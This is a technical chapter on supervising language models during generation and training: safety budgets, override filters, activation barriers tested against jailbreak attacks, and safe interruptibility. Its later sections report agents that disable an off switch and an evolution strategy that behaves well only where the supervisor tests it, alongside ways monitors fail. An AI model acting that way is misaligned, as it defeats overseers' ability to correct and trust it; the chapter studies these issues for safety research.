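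## Safety limits: tracked budgets and overrides

A per-token penalty lets the supervisor weigh extra computation against a better answer. Operators are often unwilling to accept more harm for a better answer, so they set a limit on harm. A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a reward and a safety cost $\ell_t$, which measures harm in the text. The supervisor maximizes reward while keeping the total safety cost within a *safety budget* $d$. This budget is separate from the rejection budget, which limits computation.

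### Average limits and limits on every response

The usual version limits the average cost:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\Big] \le d$$

With $d = 1$, a sampler satisfies this if nine responses in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 10. A stricter version, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a separate problem, requires the total to stay within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1:

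$$P\Big(\sum_t \ell_t \le d\Big) = 1$$

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be enough.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a simple process to compare a limit on average damage with a stricter limit on damage in every run. At each step, an agent either goes left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the run. Suppose the limit is 5. An agent that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step does 5 units of damage on average, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of runs. An agent that tracks its damage can go left exactly five times and then end the run. Both agents earn 5 on average, but only the second satisfies the stricter limit, and it can do so only because its state includes the damage so far.

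An operator can also limit the probability that a run contains any unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most $\delta$, this probability is also at most $\delta$. But the limit on the average can be much stricter than necessary. If unsafe passages always last 20 tokens, an average of 0.01 unsafe tokens per response allows such a passage in only one response in 2,000, even though the operator would have accepted one in 100.

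Methods that enforce an average limit usually convert it into a penalty per unit of safety cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* estimates this multiplier on a small calibration set and describes the result as a heuristic, without an exact guarantee, when the supervisor steers token by token. The multiplier stays the same however much safety cost the current response has already accumulated, and a harmful response can still be selected if its reward is high enough.

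### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues replace the price with a running balance. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply this idea to text in a system called InferenceGuard. The state is the prefix plus the remaining budget $z_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes after each piece of text:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell_t}{\gamma}$$

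The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less, and dividing by it keeps the balance in the units of the current step. With no discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and the update is plain subtraction. Here is a budget of 1 with three costs of 0.4:

| Piece | Budget before | Cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The third piece takes the total over budget, so the supervisor should have rejected it and looked for one that costs less than 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the three costs would count as 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, and all three pieces would fit. There is little reason to treat harm as less serious when it comes at the end of a response. Ji and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.999$, which hardly discounts the costs in a short response.

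The limit then becomes part of the objective. Ji and colleagues treat the task as minimising a cost, which is the negative of the reward, and make that cost infinite once the budget runs out:

$$\tilde{C}_t = \begin{cases} C_t & \text{if } z_t > 0 \\ \infty & \text{if } z_t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

This is an ordinary decision process with no separate constraint, so the usual Bellman equation applies. (Sootla and colleagues allow a balance of exactly zero, while InferenceGuard treats it as overspent.)

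The remaining budget adds information that a robot's position and speed don't contain, but for text it is mostly a convenience, because it can be calculated from the prefix and the starting budget. Including it still means a learned model doesn't have to reconstruct it, and Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained this way could also handle budgets it hadn't been trained on.

The method assumes that costs are never negative, so a response that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. The cost model in the InferenceGuard experiments evidently gives negative scores, because many of the average costs are below zero. A harmless opening can then offset later harm. For example, if the opening scores −2 and the rest scores 2.5, the total is 0.5, which is within a budget of 1, although the second score alone would exceed it.

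### The critic and the search

Ji and colleagues added the balance to two existing token-by-token methods and found that it didn't help, because the balance had no influence until it was spent and the methods couldn't go back afterwards. The supervisor therefore needs to predict whether a prefix will overspend before the balance runs out.

InferenceGuard's predictor, or *critic*, is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. It reads the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget, and makes two predictions:

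- whether any budget will be left at the end of the response,
- what the final task cost will be.

Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses per prompt from the base sampler, with final outcomes as targets, as in CD-FUDGE. Like prefix values, its predictions are for the case where nobody intervenes later, so it may reject a prefix that the supervisor could still have rescued.

The search resembles blockwise best-of-K but keeps many prefixes at once. In the main experiments, each round works as follows:

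1. Draw 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Give a large penalty to any continuation that the critic considers more likely than not to overspend. Score the others by their predicted task cost.
3. If none is acceptable, draw another 128, this time suppressing every token that a failed continuation used at the same position.
4. Keep the best 32 and continue from those.

When the cost model can score unfinished text, the program also checks the actual balance. If the second batch in step 3 also fails, the program keeps the best 32 anyway. It has no fallback, such as a fixed refusal, so it can return a response it has identified as unsafe.

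### An almost-sure guarantee and a 91% safety rate

Ji and colleagues prove that if the problem with the infinite penalty has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely. If it exceeded the budget with any positive probability, its expected cost would be infinite.

The result depends on two strong assumptions, that some policy keeps *every* response within the budget and that the supervisor finds the optimal policy. Without the first, no policy has a finite cost. Extending the result to a critic that takes activations as input also requires those activations to determine the costs and the next state.

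In practice, the program replaces the infinite penalty with a large number $n$, which can change the optimal policy. Suppose one policy is always safe and has a task cost of 5, while another has a task cost of 3 but overspends 1% of the time. With $n = 100$, the second policy has an average cost of 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.97, which is lower than the safe policy's 5. With $n = 1{,}000$, its average cost rises to 12.97, so the safe policy is better. The optimal value approaches the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows, but no single $n$ is large enough for every problem.

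The experiments used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and two base samplers with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver-v3, which does. The *safety rate* is the share of responses with a total cost of at most 10.

| Method | Alpaca: safety rate | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safety rate | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
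| Token-by-token steering by safety cost | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| Beam search with a tracked budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The theorem applies to an ideal policy, while the 91.04% is for a program that approximates that policy with a limited search and a trained critic, and sometimes returns an unsafe response. The results are consistent, but an operator can't use the theorem to predict how often the program will fail. The 100% for Beaver doesn't prove almost-sure safety either, because even with no failures on 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could plausibly be as high as 0.09%.

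Alpaca's failures seem to come largely from poor coverage. Choosing among 500 complete responses with a tracked budget gave a safety rate of only 65.74%. If every prompt had a 29% chance of a safe response, 500 draws would almost never all fail, so there must be many prompts to which Alpaca hardly ever responds safely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that selection from samples approaches the optimum only if the base sampler covers the optimal responses, the number of samples grows and the scoring models are accurate. Suppressing failed tokens probably helps InferenceGuard here by making the model write things it otherwise wouldn't. The KL bound for blockwise best-of-K doesn't apply to these draws, because they don't come from the base sampler.

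The results also illustrate the difference between the two kinds of limit. On Alpaca, best-of-500 with a penalty weight of 10 on safety cost had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard with the critic (−1.44 against −1.01), but only 54% of its responses stayed within the budget.

The safety rate has its own weakness because the same cost model guides the search and scores the result. An unsafe response counts as safe if the model underestimates its cost, and a response with hardly any content also counts as safe. Token-by-token steering was fairly safe by this measure, but its rewards were close to zero, partly because many of its responses were very short. InferenceGuard kept its rewards above the base sampler's, but it took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds without a supervisor.

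*Safety Game* (2025) guarantees an acceptable option by adding a safe default response to the candidates. It then chooses among them with a linear program that caps the estimated risk relative to the default. A refusal is usually a reasonable fallback when the output is only text for someone to read.

### Overriding instead of refusing

A refusal can be dangerous when a language model is controlling something. If a car is heading for an obstacle at speed and the model refuses to steer, the car crashes. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore use a *safety filter* from control theory, which has three parts:

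- The *monitor* scores the action the agent proposes.
- The *fallback policy* chooses a safe alternative.
- The *intervention scheme* decides which of the two actions to carry out. Here it allows the agent's action if the monitor's score is positive and otherwise uses the fallback.

The score depends on a *margin* $g(s)$, the distance between the current situation and failure. It is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a state is the margin at the closest approach to failure, if the system does its best to stay safe from then on:

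$$V(s) = \max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

Suppose one route has margins of 5, 2, −1 and 4 metres, and another has 3, 1, 0.5 and 1. A route's value is its smallest margin, so the first has a value of −1, which means the car hits something, and the second has a value of 0.5. The second route scores higher even though its margins have a smaller total. A safety budget adds up many small harms, whereas this value depends only on the worst moment, which makes sense for a collision.

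When the values are exact, the filter is *least restrictive*, meaning it intervenes only when allowing the action would make failure unavoidable. For example, suppose a car needs three time steps to steer around an obstacle. With five steps left, the filter lets the agent drive straight on, because the fallback can still avoid the obstacle later. With three steps left, the filter takes over. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would raise the alarm just before the collision, too late for any fallback to prevent it.

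Least-restrictive intervention leaves little room for error because the filter waits until the last moment when recovery is possible. Random next states are also a problem, because the equation that Pandya and colleagues use for training averages over the possible next values. As with safety costs, a good average can include unsafe outcomes. If an action leads with equal probability to a value of 3 or −1, the average is 1 and the monitor can approve it, even though a crash becomes unavoidable half the time.

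### Tests of the safety filter

Pandya and colleagues trained their filter, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. They tested it in three simulated environments.

In the driving environment, the agent reads a text description of the road and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard chose the actions, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller with access to the true positions. GPT-5 did so in 39.5% of runs, but it used minimal reasoning and had no training for the task. ReGuard's monitor was too permissive, approving 44% of the actions from which its fallback then failed to recover.

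ReGuard also raised the success rate of all the larger Llama agents it supervised. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This version could respond to danger only by stopping the simulation, which a real car can't do. Stopping gave it the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than the unsupervised agent's. Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because its warnings came too late.

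The second environment is a shopping site where the agent has to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the model it was trained from succeeded on five. With so few carts, this is weak evidence.

In the third environment, ReGuard gives spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only after the monitor detected danger, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. This environment tests persuasion more than judgement, because ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action. When ReGuard advised the ordinary driver at every step, the failure rate was lower still, at 15.1%, so waiting for the monitor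 seems to have made the system less safe.

Training a filter like this requires a simulator that detects failures. Collisions and shopping carts that exceed a budget are easy to detect, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator.

### Barriers inside the model

Another approach is to change the model's internal activations while it writes. A *control barrier function* $b(h)$ is a score for the internal state $h$, zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is unsafe. The controller lets the score fall only slowly as it approaches zero:

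$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b(h)$$

When $b = 0$, the score cannot fall, so a state that starts in the safe region stays there. If $b$ is negative, the same condition forces it to rise.

For a language model, nobody knows the safe region in advance. BarrierSteer, from Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, learns it from the activations of safe and unsafe responses. Every token in an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, including any harmless opening. If the current state $h_t$ has a negative score, the program replaces the model's last move, $v = h_t - h_{t-1}$, with the closest move that meets the condition. For one barrier this is

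$$u = v + \frac{\max\left(0,\ -\alpha b(h_t) - \nabla b(h_t) \cdot v\right)}{\lVert \nabla b(h_t) \rVert^2}\ \nabla b(h_t)$$

The correction pushes the state in the direction that raises the score fastest. For example, suppose a one-dimensional state with $b(h) = h$ would otherwise stay at −2. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting in the main tests, the program moves it to −1.98. At that rate, closing 1% of the remaining distance to the safe region per token, it would take 69 tokens to halve the distance.

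Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected move meets the barrier condition. Under a simplified local model of how activations change, a safe state remains safe and an unsafe one moves back toward the safe region. The result applies to the *learned* region, so it depends on the classifier's accuracy, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the words the model then samples.

The experiments measured the effect on text using four models released in 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful responses. The nine standard attacks also supplied training data, but the test requests were new. The adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence and was not in the training data.

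| Model | Standard attacks: before | After | Adaptive attack: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

Protection against familiar attacks doesn't always extend to an attacker who adapts. A larger $\alpha$ improves protection but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising it from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 29%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even at 0.01, Qwen2's accuracy on school arithmetic was 13.0%, about half its original 24.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BarrierSteer preserves performance. The other three models lost little or nothing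 at that setting.

An ordinary barrier lets the state come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe region. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin. Let $h$ now be the distance between a toxicity score and its permitted maximum, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest distance allowed. Their *barrier Lyapunov function* is

$$V(h) = \log \frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}$$

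The function $V$ grows without limit as $h$ falls toward $\varepsilon$, so a controller that keeps $V$ finite never lets $h$ reach the margin. They prove that the distance never falls below its starting value or a chosen target distance $h_c$, whichever is smaller.

The proof applies to an idealised continuous-time transformer, in which network depth plays the role of time. It requires a smooth toxicity classifier and a controller that can make arbitrarily large changes to the first token's representation. The guarantee lasts only while those changes can still influence the toxicity score, and the score must not be rising too fast at the start. The model omits random token sampling, and Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

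Their evidence beyond the proof is a simulation of a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, which generated no text. In 150 runs with a margin of 0.1, the toxicity score never passed its maximum, but 1.3% of the runs breached the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues think this may be because the simulated controller updates in steps rather than continuously, but they did not test this. The median closest distance was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier, but the controller used about 56 times as much effort. When they added disturbances of size 0.1 to the control signal, the score passed its maximum in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. At twice that size, the figures were 65% and 78%.

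## What the formulation assumes about the sampler

The formulas for rejection, controlled decoding and backtracking assume that the base sampler is a fixed source of random text that the supervisor can call any number of times. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen language model writing a paragraph that nobody reads until it is finished. It is less reasonable for an agent that runs commands, and it doesn't hold for a model that is still in training.

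### Redraws come from the same distribution

The formula $p(c)\,a(c)/Z$ holds only if every redraw comes from $p$, independently of earlier attempts. Greedy decoding breaks this because the same prefix always gives the same token, so the supervisor gets back the candidate it just rejected. Resetting the random seed to the same value before each draw has the same effect at any temperature. With a yes-or-no filter that accepts half of all candidates, five independent draws all fail about 3% of the time, while five copies of one draw all fail 50% of the time. The fix is to sample with fresh random numbers or to exclude each rejected token from later draws, as adaptive weighted rejection sampling does.

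Even with fresh random numbers, draws are independent only for a given prefix. Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common, and a filter accepts 90% of candidates on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones. The average acceptance rate is 50%, but all five of five attempts fail on about 30% of prompts, nearly always hard ones, instead of the 3% expected if every prompt had the average rate. An operator who chooses the attempt cap from the average rate will set it too low.

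Some systems tell the model that the supervisor rejected its last attempt. This changes the prompt, so the next candidate comes from a different distribution. Suppose the supervisor in the two-token sampler accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a standard notice after each rejection raises the model's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. The accepted token is then A 93.6% of the time instead of 90%, and the average number of attempts falls from 2 to 1.68. This is an improvement if only the reward matters, but an operator who wants a particular target distribution has to recalculate the acceptance probabilities for the new prompt or leave the notice out.

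### The prefix is the whole state

For plain text, the prefix contains everything that affects the next token. An agent that uses tools also depends on files, databases and other people, and the transcript records only what the agent has looked at. Two agents with identical transcripts can have different files on disk, so the value of their shared prefix is an average over situations that the supervisor can't distinguish.

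The model may not see the full transcript. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, describes agents that write each turn from a shortened or summarised history, while the training program recalculates the probabilities from the full one. The two sets of probabilities come from different prompts, so their ratio is wrong, and the error grows as the summary omits more. Histories that call for different actions can also have the same summary. If a summary dropped the two-token sampler's first token, the best single estimate of the prefix value would be 0.5, although the true value is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

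The missing information can be added to the state by storing the exact summary the model read, along with a snapshot of the files and any outside memory. Backtracking then has to restore the snapshot as well as the text. Otherwise the model continues from a shorter transcript while the effects of the deleted steps remain. Where a snapshot is impossible, the problem is partially observable, and the supervisor has to work with averages over the possible hidden states.

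### Rejected text leaves no trace

Deleting a sentence from a draft has no effect outside the draft, but nobody can withdraw a sent message, and a command may destroy something that no later command can restore. On the two-token sampler, whole-response rejection produces one bad response on average before a good one. If the program sends each response as soon as it is complete, the recipient also gets any bad ones.

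The problem is worse for methods that backtrack frequently. With a perfect scorer and a text of 100 steps, VGB writes a fiftieth step about 50 times before it finishes. If each step were a command that ran immediately, the agent would run about 50 commands at that point in the task. Streaming causes a milder version of the problem in ordinary chat, because the reader has already seen whatever the supervisor later deletes.

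The usual fix is to separate writing an action from carrying it out. The supervisor can redraw and backtrack freely while an email is a draft, and sending it becomes a separate step that the supervisor approves. The supervisor must then judge the action before its effects are known, which is harder than judging it afterwards. Once the program has sent the email, the state should rule out backtracking past that point. A correction or a refund may repair the damage, but it is a new action that lengthens the history.

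Irreversible actions also justify using more resources to check them beforehand. If the first token of the two-token sampler were irreversible, a supervisor that didn't check it couldn't undo any B.

### The supervisor has the access it needs

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the program can sample the next token after any prefix, look up the probability of any token and query the scorer on any prefix. A simple filter needs only samples. Some services return only finished replies and don't continue a text that the supervisor supplies. With these services, the supervisor can reject whole responses but can't resample from the middle of one, and the number of responses needed grows with sequence-level coverage.

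According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), the programs that run language models usually report probabilities for only the top few tokens. Suppose the reported probabilities add up to 0.97, and those of the permitted tokens among them add up to 0.01. The total permitted probability $Z$ could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, so the weights that population resampling needs are uncertain by a factor of four. Estimating a probability by sampling is possible but slow, since measuring a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 9,900 draws.

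A reported probability can also be slightly wrong. Reinforcement learning systems typically generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine, and the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) finds that the difference behaves roughly like a random shift in the token's log-odds, typically about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens. A shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.99 by 0.1%, 0.5 by 5%, and 0.01 by 10%.

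Small errors in token probabilities matter most when a method multiplies those probabilities across a response. If every token's log-probability were too high by 0.001, the probability of a 1,000-token response would be too high by a factor of 2.7, although errors in random directions would mostly cancel. A filter that uses only the text is unaffected. Methods that use probabilities should take them from the engine that sampled the tokens.

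### Every wanted output has positive probability

A supervisor can't get a token that truncation has removed, however often it redraws. In the earlier example with tokens a, b and c, top-p sampling with $p = 0.7$ removes b. Loosening the truncation fixes this and leaves the filtering to the supervisor. At temperature 1 without truncation, b has probability 0.259 and appears after about four draws on average. The supervisor can also replace the candidate with text from another source.

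Truncation causes a related problem in training. If the sampler used top-p but the training engine works with the full vocabulary, the model in training gives positive probability to tokens that the sampler could never have drawn. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two fixes. The trainer can record which tokens the sampler kept and apply the same mask when it calculates probabilities, or it can switch truncation off during sampling, as the paper's experiments do. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of reading notes, reports that the developers of that model chose the mask. Either fix makes the two sets of probabilities comparable, but only switching truncation off allows the excluded tokens to be sampled.

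### A sampler that learns under supervision

A frozen model can respond to its supervisor only through its prompt. A model in training can adapt its weights, and the supervisor's interventions then become part of what it learns from. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary decision process with one extra component, a function

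$$P_A(v \mid \pi, s)$$

that gives the probability that action $v$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy* and the distribution of executed actions the *empirical policy*. In an ordinary decision process the two are identical.

Their first example is a constraint that permits only some actions. If $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions, then

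$$P_A(v \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(v \mid s)/Z & \text{if } v \text{ is permitted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Redrawing without limit until a permitted action comes up produces exactly this distribution. It is the formula $p(c)\,a(c)/Z$ with $p = \pi$ and an acceptance rule $a$ that is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same formula to train language models, with the top-p tokens of an older copy of the model as the permitted set.

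The equivalence extends to other acceptance rules and to an attempt cap. With at most $m$ attempts and a fallback that chooses $v$ with probability $f(v)$, the executed action follows

$$P_A(v \mid \pi, s) = \left(1-(1-Z)^m\right)\frac{\pi(v \mid s)\,a(v)}{Z} + (1-Z)^m f(v)$$

where $Z$ is now the average acceptance probability. The cap matters for a learner that becomes certain of a forbidden action. Then $Z = 0$, the constraint formula divides by zero, and unlimited redrawing never ends. With a cap, the fallback decides what happens. A rejection budget fits the model too, provided the state includes the number of rejections left.

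### Four objectives for a learner

Different learning algorithms have different objectives. In an ordinary decision process, these objectives all lead to an optimal policy, so the choice of algorithm mainly affects speed and stability. When a supervisor modifies actions, the objectives lead to different behaviour.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest average reward, taking the supervisor's interventions as they come. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep adjusting toward the better ones, have this objective. The other three objectives use the value $Q(s, v)$, the expected total reward after action $v$ is carried out in state $s$. They share one equation,

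$$Q(s, v) = R(s, v) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s', v')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and they differ in the next action $v'$:

- *Bellman optimality* uses the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this objective.
- *Virtual policy value* draws $v'$ from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then carries out something else.
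- *Empirical policy value* uses the action that was actually carried out.

In each case the agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$. The last two are natural extensions of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, which learns from the next action in its recorded experience.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give an example that shows the difference. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the discount, the four objectives value the trip outside as follows:

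| Objective | Value of going outside | Robot's choice | Accounts for later interventions | Accounts for an intervention on the current action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 0.5 | Stay inside | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | 1 | Go outside | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | 1 | Go outside | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | 0.5 | Stay inside | Yes | No |

The owner wants the robot to go outside, because shutting it down in the rain was never part of the task. More generally, Langlois and Everitt prove in four propositions that reward maximisation gives the best policy for the process with interventions, while Bellman optimality and virtual policy value give the best policy for the process without them, so the agent acts as if the supervisor didn't exist. The proofs for the last two objectives are short because $P_A$ doesn't appear in their equations.

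The fourth proposition is that empirical policy values are the true values of the supervised process once an action has been carried out. The agent picks the action with the highest value as if the supervisor were certain to allow it, so it accounts for later interventions but not for an intervention on its current action.

This objective may have no solution. In one example, the supervisor replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the policy is certain to choose 3. While the policy is uncertain, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should choose it every time. Once it does, the supervisor intervenes and the value of action 3 drops from at least 2.8 to −0.8, which makes action 1, worth 2, the best choice.

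### Experiments with the four objectives

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in 10% of cases the environment switches the agent's choice. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

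Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
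| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Because of how they broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour, but their reward fell as they learned. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving differently where the supervisor tested it. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

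Ignoring interventions isn't always desirable. Two other environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies on the off-switch task, probably because of a fixed learning rate, so that result is less clear-cut than the theory.

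A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. Even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the record contains the action the agent *proposed*, because the random moves that follow drinking it then look like a property of the world. If the record contains the action that was carried out, Q-learning ignores the change to the agent's action. This method works only when the intervention depends solely on the current state and the policy's action probabilities there, so it would not work for the supervisor in the simulation test, whose decision depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

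### Safely interruptible agents

The result about Q-learning goes back to Orseau and Armstrong, who wanted an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. They had the interruption temporarily replace the agent's policy, so that from the learner's point of view the agent seems to have chosen the action itself. If $I(s)$ is the probability that someone calls for an interruption in state $s$, $\theta$ the probability that the agent obeys the call and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy it then follows, the executed action has the distribution

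$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(v \mid s) + \left(1 - \theta I(s)\right)\pi(v \mid s)$$

This is a modified-action process with a specific $P_A$. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy comes to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if the update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption led to a different action. Langlois and Everitt call this modified algorithm virtual Sarsa.

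Whether an algorithm ignores interventions depends on which next action enters its learning rule. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead attributes the difference to whether the algorithm is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy*, like Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation fails, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

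### The supervisor has to let some actions through

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent filter prevents this, because the agent never carries out a forbidden action and so never learns its value. The Bellman-optimal policy still ignores the filter, but Q-learning is not guaranteed to find it. The agent may keep proposing a forbidden action forever if its initial estimate of the action's value is high, or never propose it if the estimate is low.

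Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, proposes making the ban depend on how the agent reached the state. A robot that must not turn right twice in a row can still turn right in any square, as long as its last move wasn't a right turn. This doesn't help with text when the state is the full prefix, because each prefix has only one history, so an action banned there because of that history is always banned there.

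Orseau and Armstrong instead let some interruptions fail at random, with $\theta$ rising slowly toward 1. In one of their schedules, the failure rate can be 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state, which is still 1% after 10,000 visits. In another, it can be 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, which is 7% after a million steps. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a reply to their paper, notes that the method works only if $\theta$ rises slowly enough. An operator who interrupts a robot at the edge of a cliff can't accept failure rates like these during training.

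The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a single irreversible action can make this impossible. For environments where the assumption fails, Orseau and Armstrong use a weaker standard, which compares the agent with a policy that acts optimally from the situations the agent actually reaches. They prove that an idealised agent can meet this standard, on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. An agent that has done permanent damage can still meet it by acting well from then on.

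### What carries over to language models

Much less is certain for language models. The convergence theorems concern algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, whereas a language model shares its weights across all prefixes, most of which it will never encounter, let alone infinitely often. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, which raise the probability of text that received more reward than expected. Orseau and Armstrong left the question open for these methods.

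Langlois and Everitt tested the basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on one problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The supervisor favoured actions to which the policy gave low probability. REINFORCE finished with an average reward of −0.54, the lowest of five algorithms, although choosing at random would have earned 0. They left an explanation to future work.

The formulas for the two-token sampler suggest what to expect, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. Suppose the supervisor redraws the second token until it is good, and a trainer updates the model on the accepted responses.

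| Training rule | Signal for the first token | Likely result without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the accepted text | Write A and B equally often | Good endings, because the model has learned to copy the filtered text |
| Reinforce rewards above the average | None | Still 50% success |
| Weight each reward by $Z$, then reinforce | A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.1 | Improves as if there had been no supervisor |

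Under the second rule, every accepted response earns 1, so no response earns more than the average and the model learns nothing. The training records would show 100% success, and the operator would not discover the problem until after removing the supervisor.

The third rule multiplies each reward by the probability that the supervisor accepts a second token, which is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The weighted rewards then average to the original prefix values. This works because the rejected tokens would have earned nothing. If some of them were valuable, the weights couldn't recover that value, since no accepted response contains them.

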